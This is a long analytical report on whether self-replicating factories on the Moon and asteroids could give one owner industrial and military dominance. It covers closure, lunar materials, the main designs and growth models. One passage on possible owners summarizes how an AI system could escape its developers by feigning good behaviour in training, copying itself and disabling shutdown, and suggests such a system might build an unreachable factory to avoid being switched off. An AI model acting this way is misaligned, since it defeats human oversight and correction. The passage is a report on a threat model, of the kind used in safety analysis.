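# Self-replicating factories in space as a source of military and industrial dominance

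## The scenario and the six claims it rests on

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that can produce a working copy of itself from raw material and energy. Nobody has built one. Since the 1970s, engineers have drawn up plans for factories that would grow from local material on the Moon and asteroids, mostly for peaceful purposes such as space settlement and solar power. Since 2025, researchers who study what follows artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do) have discussed the danger that the first owner of such an industry might grow so far beyond everyone else that no rival could resist.

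In outline, the scenario begins some time after AI systems learn to do the work of engineers and machine operators, when a government lands a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon. The factory has excavators, furnaces, machine tools, solar panels, robot arms and the computers that run them. The machines dig up lunar soil, extract metals, silicon and oxygen, and build more machines. Suppose, for illustration, that the stock doubles every year. The 100 tonnes become about 100,000 tonnes after ten years and about 100 million after twenty, and by then the owner has sent more seed factories to the asteroids. The owner then uses part of this industry to build satellites, interceptors and drones, and sends them towards the Earth in numbers that no launch site on the ground could match. They shoot down whatever rivals launch and destroy the rivals' missiles, and other governments have to submit.

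That story contains six separate claims:

1. Machines can copy themselves from off-world material, without people on the spot and with few or no parts from Earth.
2. Such industry can outgrow industry on Earth, even though the same robots and the same AI would also speed up factories on the ground.
3. A head start in it lasts. Rivals who begin later do not catch up by copying, by investing more or by growing faster.
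4. Its output can become weapons that reach their targets, most of which lie on the Earth's surface or in low orbits around it.
5. Enough of these weapons would defeat any rival, including states with nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers.
6. Rivals could not stop the build-up in time, whether by attack, sabotage, control of launches or treaty.

Military dominance over everyone requires all six claims to hold for the same owner over the same years. Wealth without conquest requires only the first three. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, argues that a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without aggression or breaking any international norm. The essay sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this. This omission matters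 because a rival that foresees the growth has a reason to attack even a peaceful factory. The owner therefore still depends on rivals choosing not to attack, even if it never tries to disarm them.

Part of the conclusion may also survive if other claims fail wholly or partly. If claim 5 is false because nuclear forces would survive any number of drones and interceptors, the owner might still control the space around the Earth and overpower states that have no nuclear weapons. If the owner's weapons could destroy spacecraft but could not get through the atmosphere in useful numbers, it might still keep latecomers off the Moon and the asteroids. If a head start fades, several powers end up with large industries in space and probably an arms race, although a short lead could be enough for one disarming strike. The military conclusion can also survive a weaker version of claim 2, because the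 owner has to outproduce only its rivals' arms factories, not their whole economies. The conclusion is weakened most if the machines cannot copy themselves, because growth off the Earth then depends on shipments from the Earth and is controlled by whoever controls the launches.

### Terms, distances and travel times

The doubling time, T, is the time in which a stock of machines, or an economy's output, grows to twice its size. A stock that starts at N0 and keeps a constant doubling time reaches, after a time t,

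N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

Growth by a factor of a billion takes about thirty doublings, which is thirty years if T is a year and two and a half years if T is a month. The size of the seed has much less effect, since a seed ten times heavier saves only 3.3 doublings. By the same formula, if two owners have the same T and one starts a time L earlier, the early one stays ahead by a constant factor of 2^(L/T). With a doubling time of one year, a one-year lead means twice as many machines, and a one-month lead means about 6% more.

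In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other respects that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki adds that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now. It also says that achieving domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because a ruler may need to be safe from present and future attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to destroy each other for decades without either ruling the other.

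Delta-v (Δv) is the total change in velocity a spacecraft needs for a journey. It determines how much propellant the spacecraft needs through the rocket equation: the mass at departure divided by the mass at arrival equals e^(Δv/v), where v is the exhaust speed. Good chemical engines reach an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. With such an engine, a journey with a delta-v of 6 km/s takes 3.8 tonnes at departure for each tonne that arrives (empty tanks included), and one with a delta-v of 16 km/s takes about 35 tonnes.

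Much of the cost of leaving a planet comes from its gravity well, the region where its gravity pulls things back. Escape velocity is 11.2 km/s from the Earth's surface and 2.4 km/s from the Moon's. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, launching a kilogram off the Moon takes about 1/22 as much energy. The Moon also has no air to slow a load down, so a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches material without a rocket, could work there. These physical differences are the reason to think that a factory on the Moon could supply orbits around the Earth more cheaply than factories on the Earth can.

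The table gives rounded figures for journeys that start in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Getting there from the surface takes another 9 to 10 km/s. The figures for the main belt and Mercury assume the simplest low-energy path, with one burn at each end and no gravity assists from other planets.

| Destination | Distance from Earth | Delta-v from low Earth orbit | One-way flight time |
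|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, surface | 384,000 km | about 6 km/s | 3 to 5 days |
| Near-Earth asteroids, the easier ones | a few million to over 300 million km | about 4 to 7 km/s | several months to two years |
| Main asteroid belt (Ceres, its largest body) | 240 to 600 million km | about 10 km/s | about 15 months |
| Mercury, surface | 80 to 220 million km | about 16 km/s | about 3.5 months |

A destination's distance from Earth is a poor guide to how much propellant it takes to get there. Mercury comes nearer to Earth than Ceres does, but it moves around the Sun at about 48 km/s, compared with Earth's 30, and a spacecraft has to match that speed and then land with no atmosphere to slow it. NASA's MESSENGER probe saved propellant by swinging past Earth, Venus and Mercury, but took more than six years to enter orbit around Mercury. Some near-Earth asteroids take less propellant to reach than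 the lunar surface, but good departure dates for any one asteroid can be years apart.

Only the Moon lies in cislunar space, the region from Earth out to the Moon's orbit, which spacecraft can cross in days. A radio signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, so people on Earth could steer machines there and step in when something goes wrong. A signal takes between 13 and 33 minutes to reach Ceres, in the asteroid belt, so machines in the belt would have to run themselves.

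### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. He spoke on it at a symposium in Pasadena in September 1948 and at the University of Illinois in December 1949, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, by Burks (1969), the logician who edited his manuscripts, describes the first model. A machine floats on a lake among loose parts of a few kinds: switches and delays for computing, an artificial hand, a cutter, a welder, rigid girders, and a sensor that recognises the other parts. The machine carries a tape made of girders that lists the machine's parts and how they connect. A protruding girder stands for a one and a bare joint for a zero. The machine reads the list, picks up the parts it needs as they drift past, and assembles a second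 machine. It then builds a second tape, copies the list onto it and attaches it to the new machine, which can now do the same. Because the machine both follows the list and copies it, the list does not have to contain a description of itself.

In his Illinois lectures, published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann argued that machines below a critical size can build only things simpler than themselves. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with each machine producing others more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of simple parts, but admitted he had no good estimate.

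The proof of principle covers less than the scenario requires. Von Neumann assumed a supply of ready-made parts, whereas a lunar factory has to make its parts out of rock. He conceded that this assumption threw out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. He also left fuel and energy for later, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that nobody ever fully designed the floating machine, let alone built it. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of such machines, explains that he wanted machines that could do arbitrary useful tasks besides copying themselves. That feature applies directly to the scenario, because a factory that could only make more factories would be no military threat.

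Space engineers took up the idea in the 1970s and 1980s. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed building settlements in space from lunar material, and a 1980 NASA study sketched a lunar factory that would copy itself. Commercial interest followed much later. Centauri Dreams' *Robotic Asteroid Mining* (2017) describes a company, SpaceFab, whose founders wanted robots that would mine asteroids and build more robots from the material.

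The military argument has a separate origin. In the late 1990s, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, considered molecular-scale factories that might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. A country that fell one generation behind a rival would be outnumbered roughly two to one, so no country could safely wait. Gubrud extended the worry to any military production fully automated by advanced AI, and expected the competitors to clash in space and the oceans because nobody owns them. He did not expect a single winner, however. He thought that several powers would acquire the technology at about the same time, and that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until the technology was very refined. The urgency also depends on the fifteen-minute copying time. If the machines took a year to double, a rival would have a year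 to respond before the gap reached two to one.

The idea came back in 2025 with the prospect of AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper also published by Forethought, describes an industrial explosion in which AI and dextrous robots replace nearly all skilled human labour, so machines build more machines and the shortage of workers no longer limits growth. The paper suggests that output could double every few years or even months. A nation or company that then took the resources of space first could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance. Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world makes a similar argument about unclaimed resources, above all sunlight. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns of vast drone swarms and of nuclear arsenals that grow in step with industry. The full scenario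 combines military power with expansion into space, but the paper discusses those weapons separately from space, and its route to dominance through space involves no military action.

### Three possible owners

A state already has much of what the scenario requires, including armed forces, access to launch sites and, in a few cases, nuclear weapons that make attacking its factories dangerous. Its weak point is that its technology can leak to other countries. Forethought expects competing firms in the leading country to sell new technology abroad because each profits from the sale, and thinks a government could stop them only with a large, well-coordinated effort.

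Because one management decides what to sell, a company would leak less and could more easily pursue dominance as a goal. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before others catch up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. To pass that figure in time, the company would have to double its capital every month ($1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion). Forethought thinks doublings that fast are unlikely immediately after AGI and estimates that each would take about a year, so nine would take about nine years. In a note added later, it rates the chances higher for a company whose AI has already improved far beyond that point.

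The company's own government is the more immediate obstacle. It can send in the police or seize the launch sites, and according to the essay, it would have very strong national security reasons to do so. Moving the factory to the Moon weakens the government's control only once the factory no longer needs launches, parts or instructions from home.

The remaining candidate is an AI system acting for itself, out of its developers' control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* outlines how a system with its own goals could escape control by feigning good behaviour in training, making many copies of itself, and disabling the means of shutting it down. This case requires a stronger version of claim 1 than ownership by a state does, because a state can keep shipping computer chips to the Moon for decades, while an AI system in open conflict with humanity would have to make them there, steal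 them or trade for them.

Deterrence would also work differently against an AI system. Threatening to destroy cities restrains a government because it does not want to lose them. Whether any threat would restrain an AI system depends on what the system values and where its hardware is. The system might also aim for less than domination. If it aims only to avoid being switched off, a factory out of everyone's reach could be enough, and it would not need to defeat the nuclear powers.

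## Factories that copy themselves from lunar and asteroid material

Proposals for self-replicating space factories depend on machines that can copy themselves from lunar or asteroid material with few or no parts from Earth. Engineers measure how close a design comes to this by its closure, the share of its own parts that the factory can make. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of the 1980 summer study, divides closure into several conditions. A factory has matter closure if it can obtain and process every material it is made of, energy closure if it can generate enough power to build its copy, information closure if its own computers can direct all the work, and parts closure if it can make every one of its components. It must also make enough parts quickly enough, since a factory that makes one motor a month is too slow if each copy contains 500.

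A factory can have one kind of closure and lack another. If engineers on Earth steer its robots by radio, the factory lacks information closure, but it can grow for as long as they keep working. A factory that has all the iron it needs but cannot grind ball bearings lacks parts closure, and it stops growing when its stock of bearings runs out.

An old objection to parts closure is that it leads to an endless regress. The machine that grinds the bearings has its own parts, which need further machines to make them. NASA's team replied that the list of parts ends if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one part not already on the list. If that average is r, a factory that starts with N kinds of part eventually needs N(1 + r + r² + …) kinds, which equals N/(1 − r) when r is below one and is infinite otherwise. The list doubles at r = 0.5 and grows tenfold at r = 0.9. Industry on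 Earth proves that a complete list exists for an economy of billions of tonnes, because the world's machines, with people to run them, make all the world's machines. The team conceded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". Nobody has established it since, so a seed mass of 100 tonnes, or of 8, is a guess.

### What the last few per cent costs

If c is closure by mass, a factory that grows from M0 to M1 tonnes needs (1 − c) × (M1 − M0) tonnes of parts from Earth. The table starts from a 100-tonne seed.

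| Closure by mass | Imports to reach 100,000 tonnes | Imports to reach 100 million tonnes | Factory built per tonne imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 10,000 tonnes | about 10 million tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| 96% | about 4,000 tonnes | about 4 million tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| 99% | about 1,000 tonnes | about 1 million tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| 99.9% | about 100 tonnes | about 100,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |

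A rich state could probably import the 4,000 tonnes from Earth. Landing that much on the Moon with chemical engines takes at least 15,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit, or about 150 launches of a rocket that lifts 100 tonnes. Another thousandfold growth at the same closure would take about 150,000 launches. Imports would also continue after growth stopped. If machines last ten years, a stock of 100,000 tonnes needs 10,000 tonnes of replacements a year, and at 96% closure 400 tonnes of that comes from Earth.

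The 96% figure should be treated with caution because NASA's team took it from earlier studies of space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. Those studies estimated closure of 90 to 96%. The missing 4 to 10%, sometimes called vitamin parts, consists of light items that are hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) gives a later model of lunar industry, in which electronics account for about 390 kg of the 7.7 tonnes of equipment. A factory that could make everything except its electronics would therefore reach only about 95% closure.

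Chips are the hardest vitamin parts to make in space. In his 2016 paper *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Alex Ellery counts around 30 physical and chemical processes in a chip foundry, puts its price at about $10 billion, and calls it "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. One of today's most advanced lithography machines, used to print the circuit patterns, weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed in the 1980 study. Older kinds of chip need lighter tools but still require very pure materials and many chemicals.

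Chips are light, so a state could keep importing them from Earth up to a point. If chips made up only 0.1% of the factory's mass, a factory that grew to 100 million tonnes would need 100,000 tonnes of them. The world's chip makers buy roughly 14,000 tonnes of silicon wafers a year, based on the wafer area that the industry body SEMI reported for 2024. A space industry of that size would have to make its own chips or build many more chip plants on Earth.

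Bearings and precision tools are also difficult to make because errors accumulate from one copy to the next, unlike in a digital file. A lathe with crooked guides cuts crooked parts, and a lathe built from those parts will have the same fault unless the factory has accurate gauges to check against. Ellery had a simple version of this problem with his first printed motor. The printer laid down plastic in layers so coarse that the moving parts rubbed badly, and his group had to build the next version from aluminium and steel to show that the principle worked. Lubricants are also a problem because most are oils made of carbon and hydrogen, and ordinary oils evaporate in a vacuum.

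### What the Moon, asteroids and Mercury are made of

Matter closure depends on the composition of the ground at the factory site. The next table uses the NASA team's average composition for soil from the lunar maria, the Moon's dark plains, and the team's assumption that the plant recovers 93% of each element.

| Element | Share of soil by mass | Soil to process per tonne of the element |
|---|---|---|
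| Oxygen | 41% | 2.6 tonnes |
| Silicon | 20% | 5.3 tonnes |
| Iron | 13% | 8 tonnes |
| Aluminium | 6.8% | 16 tonnes |
| Titanium | 3.1% | 35 tonnes |
| Carbon | 104 parts per million | about 10,000 tonnes |
| Nitrogen | 95 parts per million | about 11,000 tonnes |
| Hydrogen | 55 parts per million | about 20,000 tonnes |
| Chlorine | 26 parts per million | about 42,000 tonnes |
| Copper | 14 parts per million | about 75,000 tonnes |

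Based on these figures, structures, glass, solar cells and oxygen for rockets look easy to make, but plastics look very hard. A tonne of polyethylene, which is about 86% carbon, would take nearly 9,000 tonnes of soil. Chips are also harder to make, because chip plants use carbon-based solvents and light-sensitive coatings, as well as large volumes of pure nitrogen, and silicon is usually purified with chlorine compounds. A plant can recycle much of this material, but whatever leaks is hard to replace on the Moon.

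NASA's team measured the difficulty with an extraction ratio, the tonnes of soil a factory must process for each tonne of machinery it builds. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry has a ratio of 2,984. One that the team designed around 18 elements has a ratio of 45, so a 100-tonne copy takes 4,500 tonnes of soil instead of about 300,000. In every version, reaching 90% closure requires a ratio of only 2 to 14, and the rarest elements account for nearly all of the increase beyond that. An appendix to the study estimates that a factory producing all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Designing machines around what the ground contains avoids this problem. The team's factory, for example, uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt instead of copper wire insulated with plastic.

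The outlook for getting carbon and nitrogen on the Moon has improved since 1980. Permanently shadowed craters near the lunar poles hold ice that contains carbon and nitrogen compounds as well as water. Metzger and colleagues conclude that the Moon has every element industry needs, and they expect to make plastics and rubber from the ice. The evidence for the ice comes from instruments in orbit and from a deliberate crash in 2009 that threw up a plume of material. No machine has yet sampled the ice on site or mined it. A factory that depends on it would have to work in or near some of the coldest places known in the solar system.

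Ellery's 2017 paper *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* includes a table of lunar substitutes for the usual materials. To avoid carbon where possible, Ellery replaces other plastics and oils with silicones, whose molecules have a backbone of silicon and oxygen. He replaces copper wire with an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt. Several of his substitutes need metals that lunar soil contains very little of. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* lists nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium as coming from asteroids that struck the Moon and left metal in the impact basins. Ellery expects to find such metal under mascons, places where the Moon's gravity is unusually strong. Nobody has drilled there to check, and geologists attribute most mascons to dense rock that rose from the interior and lava that later filled the basins.

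Asteroids would supply many of the elements that are scarce on the Moon. Iron meteorites, which are pieces of metallic asteroids, are mostly iron, with 5 to 30% nickel, some cobalt and traces of platinum. They have almost no silicon, aluminium or water. Carbon-rich asteroids contain water bound up in clay minerals, organic compounds, and rock with iron and magnesium. The samples that NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe brought back from the asteroid Bennu are more than 4% carbon, about 400 times the share in lunar soil. Of the places considered here, a body like Bennu has the best chemistry for a factory that must work without supplies from Earth, but it has almost no gravity and radio signals take minutes to reach it.

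Mercury gets about seven times as much sunlight as Earth and has ice in its polar craters. The MESSENGER probe found a surface rich in magnesium, with several per cent sulphur and some carbon as graphite. The surface is only 1 or 2% iron, even though most of the planet is an iron core, so steel would be harder to make there than on the Moon. The trip is long and takes a lot of propellant, so Mercury makes more sense as a place for a mature industry to expand to than as a place to start one.

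### The main designs

Three bodies of work supply most of the numbers that people quote about self-copying factories in space. The figures below are assumptions or estimates.

| | Mass sent from Earth | Time per copy or generation | Power | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 100 tonnes | 1 year, after a year of setting up | 1.7 MW | complete in principle, 90–95% as the cheaper choice |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 to 41 tonnes in all | 2 years, for six generations | 64 kW at first | rises to 100% by the sixth generation |
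| Ellery | 1 tonne, as an illustration | 6 months | solar heat, which vacuum tubes turn into electricity | close to 100% |

The seed in NASA's study lands in a pod. Its robots put up a temporary solar array and level the ground, and over the first year five of them use focused sunlight to melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs. The robots set up a chemical plant, a casting workshop and an assembly shop on this floor. The chemical plant separates the soil into its elements with hydrofluoric acid, and the workshop casts parts from metal and basalt and trims them with lasers. A roof of solar cells covers the whole factory, a disk about 120 m across. The factory then makes 100 tonnes a year of the same kinds of machinery it contains.

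The team chose both round numbers as trial values. One hundred tonnes was about what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it fell within the range of earlier estimates, which were 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-copying lunar factories and 433 tonnes for one on an interstellar probe. The team then estimated the mass of each subsystem, and the total came to between 63 and 146 tonnes, with the chemical plant alone accounting for 15 to 76 tonnes. That range includes 100 tonnes, but it is wide enough to fit many other seed masses. The estimated power demand was between 0.47 and 11.5 MW. The team called its figures "only crude estimates" and offered the design, which it did not build, as a proof of principle.

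Metzger and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, propose starting with a partial factory that cannot copy itself. The first shipment has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots steered by people on Earth. This equipment builds a second generation that is worse than the first, because early lunar alloys will be poor and the parts have to be 2.5 times as heavy to compensate. Later generations improve. Shipments from Earth consist of complete machines at first, then boxes of electronics, then only chips, and by the fifth generation the Moon has its own lithography machines. If the factory runs at half speed until it is independent, 12 tonnes from Earth become 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 robots. At full speed, 41 tonnes become 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots.

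These results come from a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time. The model treats each later generation as a scaled version of the first, so it barely accounts for the difficulty of building a chip plant on the Moon. That difficulty is represented mainly by targets, such as making 90% of the electronics locally in the third generation and 99% in the fifth. The full-speed case also assumes that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, when commercial machines managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the real speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. The team proposes printing moulds and casting the parts in aluminium or iron, a sensible remedy that would probably close much of that gap. The team calls its assessment "very rough" and leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of steering the robots. A follow-up, *Space Development and Space Science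 Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), brings people into the plan, describing a nearby human outpost as highly desirable during the early stages. It estimates that the outpost and the industrial hardware together would cost less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the International Space Station's partner nations, which is affordable.

Ellery aims for nearly full closure from the start, so he has to do without modern chips. He concentrates on electric motors and simple electronics because he thinks a machine that can print these can make almost any other machine, since lathes, drills, pumps and robot arms are arrangements of motors. For computing he proposes vacuum tubes wired as networks of artificial neurons. His group has built motors with some printed parts and a circuit of two artificial neurons that steers a desktop rover around obstacles. In 2017 Ellery wrote that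 the group had not yet printed any electronics, and he expected a working prototype of a self-copying printer by about 2023. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) still describes a design for such a machine.

Ellery's approach sacrifices computing power. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and weighed some 27 tonnes, and a cheap modern chip far outperforms it. Tubes cannot run a factory's advanced AI or drones that find their own targets. Claim 1 therefore supports the rest of the scenario only if the owner imports chips or builds a chip foundry off the Earth.

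Ellery and Metzger disagree less about the foundry than they appear to. Ellery envisions a compact machine that carries everything it needs to copy itself, and no such machine could include a chip plant. Metzger's team drops that idea. In its plan, a single laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, much as a few cities make them for the whole Earth, so the industry reaches closure although no single site does. This route is more believable, but it delays complete independence until the industry has grown to perhaps tens of thousands of tonnes. Until then, an owner cut off from the Earth would need a large stockpile of chips.

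### Low gravity, vacuum, dust and heat

Bulldozers and excavators rely on their weight. When a machine pushes a blade into the ground, the ground pushes back, and only the machine's weight gives its wheels or tracks the grip to hold it in place. Metzger's excavators have a mass of 89 kg each, and on the Moon they would weigh as much as 15 kg does on Earth. They can dig by taking shallow bites, or by filling themselves with soil as ballast, but each moves less soil than it would on Earth. The method fails on a near-Earth asteroid, where gravity is between a millionth and a thousandth of a metre per second squared, according to *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026). A one-tonne machine there weighs at most about as much as an apple does on Earth. A drill would push the machine off the surface unless it had anchors or gripped the rock with several limbs. Loose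 material can also drift off, so a mine needs a bag or other enclosure.

In a vacuum, electron beams can melt and weld metal without a vacuum chamber, and thin coatings go on cleanly. But without air, a factory can only get rid of waste heat by conducting it into the ground, which is a poor conductor, or by radiating it away. A good radiator at 27 °C sheds about 400 watts per square metre. If nearly all of the 1.7 MW in NASA's design ends up as heat at that temperature, the factory needs about 4,000 square metres of radiator, more than a third of its floor area. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a furnace at several hundred degrees needs a far smaller radiator. Motors and computers have to stay cool, so they need most of the area. At lunar noon, the ground reaches 127 °C and heats the radiators.

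The Moon's dust is sharp because no wind or water has worn it smooth, and it clings to surfaces by static charge. It gets into bearings and seals and coats solar panels and radiators. Ellery leaves dust out of his analysis because it is a problem for every lunar machine. But the damage compounds in a factory that copies itself, because the factory can grow only with what it produces beyond repairs and replacements, and it stops growing if it wears out as fast as it builds.

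Night on the Moon lasts about two weeks, and temperatures fall to −190 °C. Most of the surface gets too little sun to run a factory even half the time. Metzger and colleagues assume that factories could run 40% of the time there and 70% of the time on high ground near the poles. In their model, this difference changes the final size of the industry more than tenfold. The good sites near the poles are few, small and close to ice, which makes them the obvious places for rival operators to compete over.

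Engineers have handled each of these conditions in spacecraft, and none of them rules out a factory, but together they make it hard to know how long the machines would last. Li and colleagues count the lack of realistic test sites among the main obstacles to space mining, since no laboratory on Earth can easily combine low gravity, vacuum, radiation and real lunar soil.

### What machines have done so far

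Li and colleagues divide space mining into six stages: prospecting from orbit, exploring the surface, small-scale sampling, bulk excavation, extracting the useful material, and using it in construction or transporting it to Earth. Space agencies have done the first three. Robots have brought back just over 4 kg of material from the Moon and asteroids. Nearly all of it came from two Chinese missions to the Moon, Chang'e 5 with 1.73 kg in 2020 and Chang'e 6 with 1.94 kg in 2024. OSIRIS-REx returned 122 grams from the asteroid Bennu in 2023, and Japan's Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams from the asteroid Ryugu in 2020. Apollo astronauts collected 382 kg. Even the economical version of NASA's design, with 18 elements, would process 4,500 tonnes of soil a year, over a million times the robots' total. The robotic missions were designed only to collect samples, so no one has any experience of bulk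 excavation from which to estimate how fast excavators break down.

Companies have got no further than the agencies. Li and colleagues list 13 firms founded since 2007 and mark two, Moon Express and Deep Space Industries, as defunct. Planetary Resources, an early asteroid-mining company, ran short of money, and the blockchain firm ConsenSys bought it in 2018. AstroForge, an American start-up, launched a small probe, Odin, towards a near-Earth asteroid in February 2025 and lost contact with it soon afterwards. None of the 13 has extracted a saleable material from the Moon or an asteroid.

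Tests on Earth have gone better. In one common process, a reactor heats lunar soil with hydrogen, which combines with oxygen from the iron minerals to form water. An electric current then splits the water, and the hydrogen goes back into the reactor. Another process uses carbon in a similar way at higher temperatures. NASA and its partners ran both on the slopes of Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010, and Metzger and colleagues got some of the data for their chemical plants there. Work on metals is at an earlier stage. Walls and colleagues at Carleton University published a reactor demonstration for extracting aluminium in 2024, and Blue Origin announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells and wire from simulated lunar soil. According to the review *Ceramics* (2025), most research on lunar resources has dealt with polar ice and with raw soil as a building material, and little has covered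 the many useful ceramics. The nearest thing to industrial production beyond Earth has been an experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover that made 122 grams of oxygen between 2021 and 2023 from Martian air, which does not have to be mined.

Several agencies plan to move from science towards resources between 2026 and 2030. Li and colleagues describe plans that include VIPER, a NASA rover that would map ice near the lunar south pole, and IPEx, a NASA robot for digging and hauling soil. The company Interlune wants to harvest helium-3, a rare gas used in very cold refrigeration. In February 2026 SpaceX announced that it intends to build satellites in factories on the Moon and launch them with a mass driver, but it gave no factory design. Of these plans, only SpaceX's involves manufacturing on the scale that the scenario needs.

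On Earth, robots have run parts of factories without people for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots and a staff of about 100 would make other robots. The company's machines have since run unattended for weeks at a time, and driverless trucks and drills work in many open-pit mines. These sites are nowhere near closed, because they buy steel, chips, cutting tools and lubricants from thousands of other firms and need technicians when something breaks in an unfamiliar way. Similarly, the RepRap, a desktop 3D printer designed to copy itself, prints its own plastic parts, but its owner has to supply the metal rods, motors and electronics and assemble the copy by hand.

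Better AI would help most with information closure. On asteroids too far away for remote control, it could steer the robots and diagnose faults in place of people. It could also search for simpler machines with fewer kinds of parts, which would reduce the minimum size of a closed factory. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argues in issue 471 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that space mining suits AI for these reasons. He thinks companies run by AI might be mining asteroids by 2033, but gives no basis for the date. Even a very capable AI would have to work with soil that contains 104 parts per million of carbon, and it would have to run furnaces and bearings in real lunar dust for months or years to learn how long they last. Metzger and colleagues allowed about 20 years from the first landing to full independence, and nobody has yet landed the first shipment.

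## How fast such industry could grow

Claim 2 is that industry in space can outgrow industry on Earth, even though the same robots and AI would also speed up factories on Earth. No factory exists in space, so the detailed growth estimates are based on economies on Earth.

### An economy that builds its own workers

The most detailed estimate is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job in industry and that no other technology improves. Growth then depends on how quickly the existing machines, buildings and power plants can produce another set like them.

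He starts from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, as Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, Binder works out the materials it uses up (A), the machines and buildings it holds (B), and the part of those that wears out in a year (D). If x lists the output of every industry and consumers take nothing, then

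x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The three terms on the right are the goods used to make other goods, replace worn-out machines, and add new ones. The growth rate g is the same for every industry. Only one value of g makes every output positive, and it is the fastest rate the economy can sustain. Binder calls it the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who also worked out the logic of self-copying machines.

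If each dollar's worth of machines in a single industry makes 75 cents' worth of new machines a year, and 15 cents' worth of those replace old ones, the stock grows at a rate of 0.60 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 14 months in this case.

Binder gets a growth rate of 0.61 per year from the real tables, a doubling time of 1.1 years, assuming that labour is free and plants run their present hours. Tables for other rich countries give similar results. The next table assumes that plants run longer hours and adds the main costs one at a time.

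| Costs included | Doubling time, plants staffed day and night with normal stoppages | Doubling time, plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Also poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels | 12 months | 7 months |
| Also the time to build and install | 14 months | 9 months |
| Also goods for people to consume | 26 months | 15 months |

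Replacing the workers with robots costs little. A humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock does about $260,000 of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, the 11 months in the table would become 18. Consumption makes the largest difference, and a government that expects a war could hold it down.

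These rates apply to an economy in which construction and machinery make up more than a third of output, compared with about 6% now. The United States cannot switch to such an economy at once, because it has too few of the machine tools that make other machines. When Binder models the change industry by industry, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time and two more to double again. Electricity grows slowly because the sector is already large and each new plant needs a lot of capital.

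He also calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its machines must run to produce enough to replace themselves, counting everything their suppliers use. An economy cannot grow faster than its slowest industry allows. The figures below leave out offices and other things that only human workers need.

| Industry | Payback time today | Payback time if solar panels supply the power |
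|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

The whole economy grows more slowly than any single industry's payback time suggests, because each industry also has to supply the others. The growth of a solar-powered economy is limited mainly by how quickly it can add panels and batteries. Factories in space would probably run on sunlight too, so a similar limit could apply to them.

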